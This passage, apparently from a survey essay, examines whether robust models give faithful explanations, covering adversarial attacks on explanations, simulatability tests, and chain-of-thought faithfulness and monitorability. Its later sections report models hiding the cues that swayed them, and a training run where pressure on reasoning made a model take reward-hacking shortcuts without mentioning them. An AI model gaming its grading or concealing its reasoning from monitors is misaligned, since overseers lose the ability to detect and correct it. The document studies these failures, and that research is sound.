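Robustness also has an exact link to one kind of explanation, and this link doesn't depend on how the explanation looks. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that guarantees the model's answer as long as those features keep their values. It is minimal if no feature can be left out without losing the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, compute such reasons with programs designed to find adversarial examples. They require the guarantee to hold only for inputs within a distance ε of the original.

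The procedure starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it searches for an input within distance ε that changes the model's answer. If it finds one, the feature is necessary and is fixed again. Otherwise the feature stays free. A model with five features needs five searches.

The example classifier has three inputs. It outputs 1 if the first input is between 0 and 2 and four times the first input is at least the sum of the other two. Otherwise it outputs 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which produces the output 1, and the inputs may change by a total of 1.

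1. Release the first input. Setting it to 0 changes the answer, so it has to stay fixed.
2. Release the second input. It can rise to 2 at most, which makes the sum 3. This is still below 4, so the answer holds and the input stays free.
3. Release the third input as well. The two together can still rise by only 1 in total, so the answer holds again.

The first input alone is a sufficient reason. If the inputs could change by a total of 3, the sum could reach 5, and all three inputs would be necessary.

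In this sense robust models have shorter explanations, but these can be uninformative. If no change within distance ε alters the answer, the procedure releases every feature and returns an empty list. That correctly explains why nearby inputs get the same answer, but it doesn't show which features the model uses. A larger ε would be more informative, though the search takes longer.

The guarantee also requires a search program that never misses an attack, which limits how large the model can be. Huang and Marques-Silva tested 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. These networks are larger than the roughly 20 units that earlier exact methods could handle, but far smaller than even BERT. If the search runs out of time on a feature, the procedure can keep that feature fixed. The resulting reason is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

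Sufficient reasons differ from annotators' explanations, which defend the label. For the model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping", that one word is a sufficient reason, because no change to the other words can alter the answer. This formal reason reveals the model's shortcut, but it doesn't explain whether the word should count in favor of the answer, or why.

A counterpart to this method, the contrastive explanation, is closer to an error explanation. It is a minimal set of features that can change the answer when only those features are free to vary. In the Mora García example, "laid waste to" and "another individual" might each contain such a set, in which case both explanations would be correct. Unlike the writer's guess, neither would describe what went wrong with the phrase.

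## Are a robust model's own explanations reliable?

Attribution methods and exact searches explain a model from the outside. A language model can also explain its own answer in writing, and the Dynabench proposal requires that explanation to be faithful. Robustness alone does not guarantee this, because a robust model's explanation may not survive an attack even when its answer does.

### Explanations that contradict each other

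Camburu and colleagues attacked explanations directly in *Make Up Your Mind!*, using a model trained on e-SNLI. They kept the premise fixed and searched for a second hypothesis that would make the model contradict its first explanation. One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

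Camburu and colleagues first generated opposites of the model's explanation, either by deleting "not" or by moving the explanation's key words into another label's template. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". They trained a second network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, and used it to propose hypotheses that might lead the original model to give one of these opposites. They then gave each new hypothesis to the original model and checked whether its explanation matched one of the opposites word for word.

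A search starting from 9,824 test items found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, or 540 after duplicates were removed. In a hand-checked sample of 100, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the items. The search probably missed others because it required an exact match. Such contradictions are hard to find by hand, and three manual searches found none.

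A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a dog in a picture when asked one question and misses it when asked another. Its explanations would contradict each other, yet both could describe what the model did. Their e-SNLI model writes the explanation first, and a separate network then chooses the label from the explanation alone. "Snowboarding is not done outside" therefore led to the answer "contradiction", even though it is a bad reason. Because the label depends only on the explanation, a contradictory explanation usually changes the answer too, so the experiment can't show whether explanations and answers can fail separately.

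Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, made the search for contradictions faster and broader by taking antonyms and unrelated nouns from a knowledge base. For WT5-base, a small model trained to explain its answers, the new search found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI items in 40 minutes, compared with 2.19% in ten days for the old search. For NILE, another e-SNLI system, the new search found contradictions for 3.13% of items. Both models label about 91% of e-SNLI correctly, so their accuracy doesn't reveal that WT5-base is four times as prone to contradictions as NILE.

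People's ratings of the explanations did not reliably predict contradictions either. On CoS-E, raters preferred WT5-base's explanations to those of the older system CAGE, although the search found contradictions more than twice as often for WT5-base (0.95% against 0.42%). But on e-SNLI, the better-rated system had fewer contradictions. Adding relevant facts from the knowledge base to the input lowered WT5-base's contradiction rate on e-SNLI only from 12.88% to 11.45%.

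### Right answers with wrong explanations

In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked small models that answer questions about photographs and explain their answers. They either replaced a word in the question with a near-synonym or removed an object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. Their examples show that the answer and the explanation can fail separately.

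| Question | Change | Answer afterwards | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this room clean? | "Clean" becomes "neat" | Still "yes", which is right | "There is a toilet and a sink": true, but no reason |
| Is this an old photo? | People removed | Still "no", which is right | "It is in black and white": false, and a reason for "yes" |
| Is this the ocean? | Dog removed | Changes to "yes", which is wrong | Mentions trees and a lake: a reason for "no" |
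| Is this at an event? | "An event" becomes "an invitational" | Changes to "no", which is wrong | "There are no people in the picture": false |

A robustness test that checks only answers would count the first two cases as successes.

Yeh and colleagues also rated the explanations that accompanied correct answers. On the VQA-X dataset, the average correctness rating was 2.39 after they removed objects, compared with 2.98 and 3.03 after two attacks that subtly alter the whole image. On A-OKVQA, it was 2.72, compared with 3.00 and 3.09.

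These gaps may overstate the damage. The attack removes an object that the dataset's own explanation mentions, so that explanation may no longer fit the edited photo. If it is still the standard for the ratings, a model that accurately describes the edited photo will lose points. The "black and white" explanation is a clearer failure because the photo is still in color.

### Highlights that move while the answer stays

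The most thorough study of this problem concerns highlights. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested two-stage systems like those of Chen and colleagues, with a selector and a predictor. Zhang and colleagues tried to change the highlight without changing the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues had tried to change the answer.

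Their attack inserts 25 words or word fragments into every text, in five groups of five. A program that can see inside the model chooses them to maximize

change in the highlight − β × change in the answer

where β controls how strongly the program avoids changing the answer. In one version, the goal is to stop the selector from choosing the words it chose before. In the other, it is to make the selector choose only the inserted words.

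Zhang and colleagues tried both versions on five models and five datasets: film, beer and hotel reviews, FEVER and MultiRC. They built each model with BERT and with an older kind of network, and trained it with and without human highlights, giving 200 tests. The models' highlights changed considerably, while their answers stayed mostly the same.

They give exact figures for one model, SPECTRA, on beer reviews. The table compares their attack with the handwritten sentences that Chen and colleagues used.

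| | Words chosen to move the highlight | Handwritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.67% → 91.13% | 91.07% → 76.92% |
| Match with human highlights | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Share of the inserted text that SPECTRA highlighted | 51.13% | 14.91% |
| Share of the original highlight that remained | 58.48% | 83.29% |
| Same, counting only words that people had also highlighted | 83.08% | 90.74% |

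The first attack lowered accuracy by only half a point but reduced the highlights' match with people's by 30%. SPECTRA still highlighted most of the words that people had also chosen, so much of the loss probably came from inserted words being added to the highlights. The handwritten sentence, by contrast, seems to have caused wrong answers but left the highlights steady. But the highlight scores cover only the reviews whose answer didn't change, so they don't show what happened to the highlights when the attack succeeded.

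In another model, the highlights for 57% of the affected beer reviews ended up favoring punctuation and other meaningless tokens. The predictor could still answer correctly, perhaps because it learns alongside the selector and can come to rely on whatever the selector passes on. The highlight still accurately shows what the predictor read, but it no longer gives a person a reason for the answer. For these systems, then, a moved highlight is better evidence that the answer has a bad basis than that the highlight misreports what the predictor read.

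**Training on human highlights did not prevent the shift.** Selectors trained on them matched human highlights better before the attack, but under attack they selected more inserted and meaningless words and dropped some of the words they had correctly chosen. They kept human-marked words more often than the other words they had highlighted. BERT's match with human highlights also fell, generally by more points than the older network's but by a smaller share of its higher starting level.

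**Training for robust answers did not help significantly either.** Zhang and colleagues trained one of the five models with Li and colleagues' data, in which names and numbers were replaced, and tested it on film reviews and MultiRC. Its highlights were about as easy to move as before, and on film reviews the version with the older network became more vulnerable.

This is nearly a direct test of whether making a model robust makes its explanations reliable, and the result is negative, but the test is narrow. Learning to ignore a changed name does little to prepare a model for strings of nonsense, and the training did not reward the model for keeping its highlights stable. Chen and colleagues had trained selectors to reject inserted Wikipedia sentences, which is closer to the skill this attack tests. The explanations were also highlights from small models, whereas Dynabench collected written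 ones.

A person can easily spot the attack, since a hotel review containing "florida 3,094 as day the" looks odd. The attack works best with access to the model's internals, although word strings found for one model were only slightly less effective on others. It is mainly useful as a counterexample, showing that a model's answer can stay the same while the words highlighted to explain it change.

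### Do explanations help predict a large model?

An explanation that never changes could still be false, so its stability doesn't show that it is faithful. Simulatability is one test of faithfulness for language models.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers. It has yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and flattery. The questions come from templates with five blanks, and some of the phrases that fill them appear only in the test questions. Most questions have no objectively right answer. If they had one, an observer could predict an accurate model's answers just by solving the problems, and a textbook passage would pass for an explanation of the model.

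For each test question, the observer, GPT-4, receives the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers and, except in the control condition, an explanation of each answer. It never receives an explanation for the test question, so no explanation can reveal the answer. It then estimates the probability that the model will answer yes. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and actual probabilities, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

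| What GPT-4 saw with each answer | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The words with the highest integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently improved predictions. Vicuna's own explanations made them worse on average, mainly because they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about situational awareness.

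GPT-4 benefited from good explanations when Mills and colleagues repeated the test with a simple artificial model whose workings they knew. Its error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which blanks mattered, and 0.16 with the exact weights. On a sample of the real questions, ten people also got no clear overall benefit from any of the four methods, though written explanations helped them with hiring decisions.

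The comparison with the artificial model is a little unfair to the four methods. The artificial model's descriptions covered the whole model, while each method explained one answer at a time, so GPT-4 had to generalize from ten cases. The two language models were also small and are now old.

Newer models do better on the test by Mayne and colleagues, where the observer only has to predict the model's behavior on a close variant of the explained case. Self-explanations improved predictions for every model, so they evidently contain information about behavior, but even the best closed less than 40% of the gap to perfect prediction. Neither study compared ordinary models with versions trained to be robust.

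### What models leave out

An explanation can help people predict most of a model's answers and still leave out what caused a particular one. Researchers can test for this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the explanation includes the addition.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention cues that sway their answers. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The cues they tested lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points because the models shifted toward the answers the cues favored. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

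Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, disclosed more but still left out a lot. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

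These rates can be the same for two models even when the more robust one gives far fewer misleading explanations. Suppose a hint changes an ordinary model's answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. A robust model changes its answer on only 4 questions and mentions the hint once. Both models mention the hint in 25% of the cases where it changes their answer, but the ordinary one gives 30 misleading explanations and the robust one gives 3. Robustness would then make misleading explanations rarer without making the model more likely to mention a hint that does change its answer.

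Written reasoning is still useful to an observer. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that observers detect misbehavior better by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative. A model's reasoning can leave out one hint and still show much of what else the model is doing.

### Rewarding explanations for how they look

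What a model mentions in its written reasoning also depends on what its training rewards. Google studied this using reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly. To estimate the effect of training, Google analyzed an existing run in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning and put direct pressure on it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in its reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

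The 61% drop was in vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned probably fell much less. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Of these, the model would have mentioned about 80, down from 89, and not mentioned about 46, up from 11. Someone who tracked the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

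In a similar run at Google, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although this compares only two runs.

A related risk is that training on human explanations of labels rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. One e-SNLI annotator explains that inspecting a uniform contradicts sleeping because nobody does both at once. No annotator writes that "sleeping" usually goes with "contradiction" in this dataset. A model trained to imitate these explanations is rewarded for giving the annotator's reason even when it picked the label because of the word "sleeping".

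The analogy has limits. In Google's run, training apparently discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts while still rewarding it for taking them. Training a model to imitate explanations doesn't specifically discourage it from admitting shortcuts, and learning a good reason may lead it to use that reason. Ludan and colleagues found that writing explanations before the answer made GPT-3 much less dependent on planted cues, which a change in the wording of its explanations couldn't achieve alone. The risk is probably greater for models that write the label first, because the explanation then can't affect the answer.

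Error explanations would create a different problem. If annotators often wrote that a model had failed to recognize an idiom, a model trained to imitate them might generate the same explanation for its own error, whatever the actual cause.

Training can instead reward text for what it reveals about the model. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward written reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The method needs no human labels. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training, and it made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

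This reward fits the purpose of an explanation better than similarity to human writing does. But it can't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful, because reasoning that simply states the answer also predicts it. Simulatability tests have the same problem with explanations that leak the label.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. If the model could have answered just as well without it, the reasoning may be an accurate account of how it got the answer or an argument added for show, and readers can't tell which from its quality.

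In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how this need changes as OpenAI's models improve. One of their measures is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning. They relate this to perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones.

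Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collects further evidence for the same correlation. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

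Wang, Low and colleagues rightly call their measures "imperfect proxies". A model that can reason silently can give unfaithful explanations, but we can't infer from that ability how often it does. Similarly, a person who can add 17 and 25 in their head may still write down the steps honestly.

Better pretraining probably makes models harder to fool, and it also makes them less dependent on the reasoning they write. Explainability may therefore not keep up with robustness in later generations of models, even if robustness itself does no harm to explanations. None of these studies measured adversarial robustness. Testing this would require attacking the same models' answers and checking whether their written reasoning still predicts what they do.
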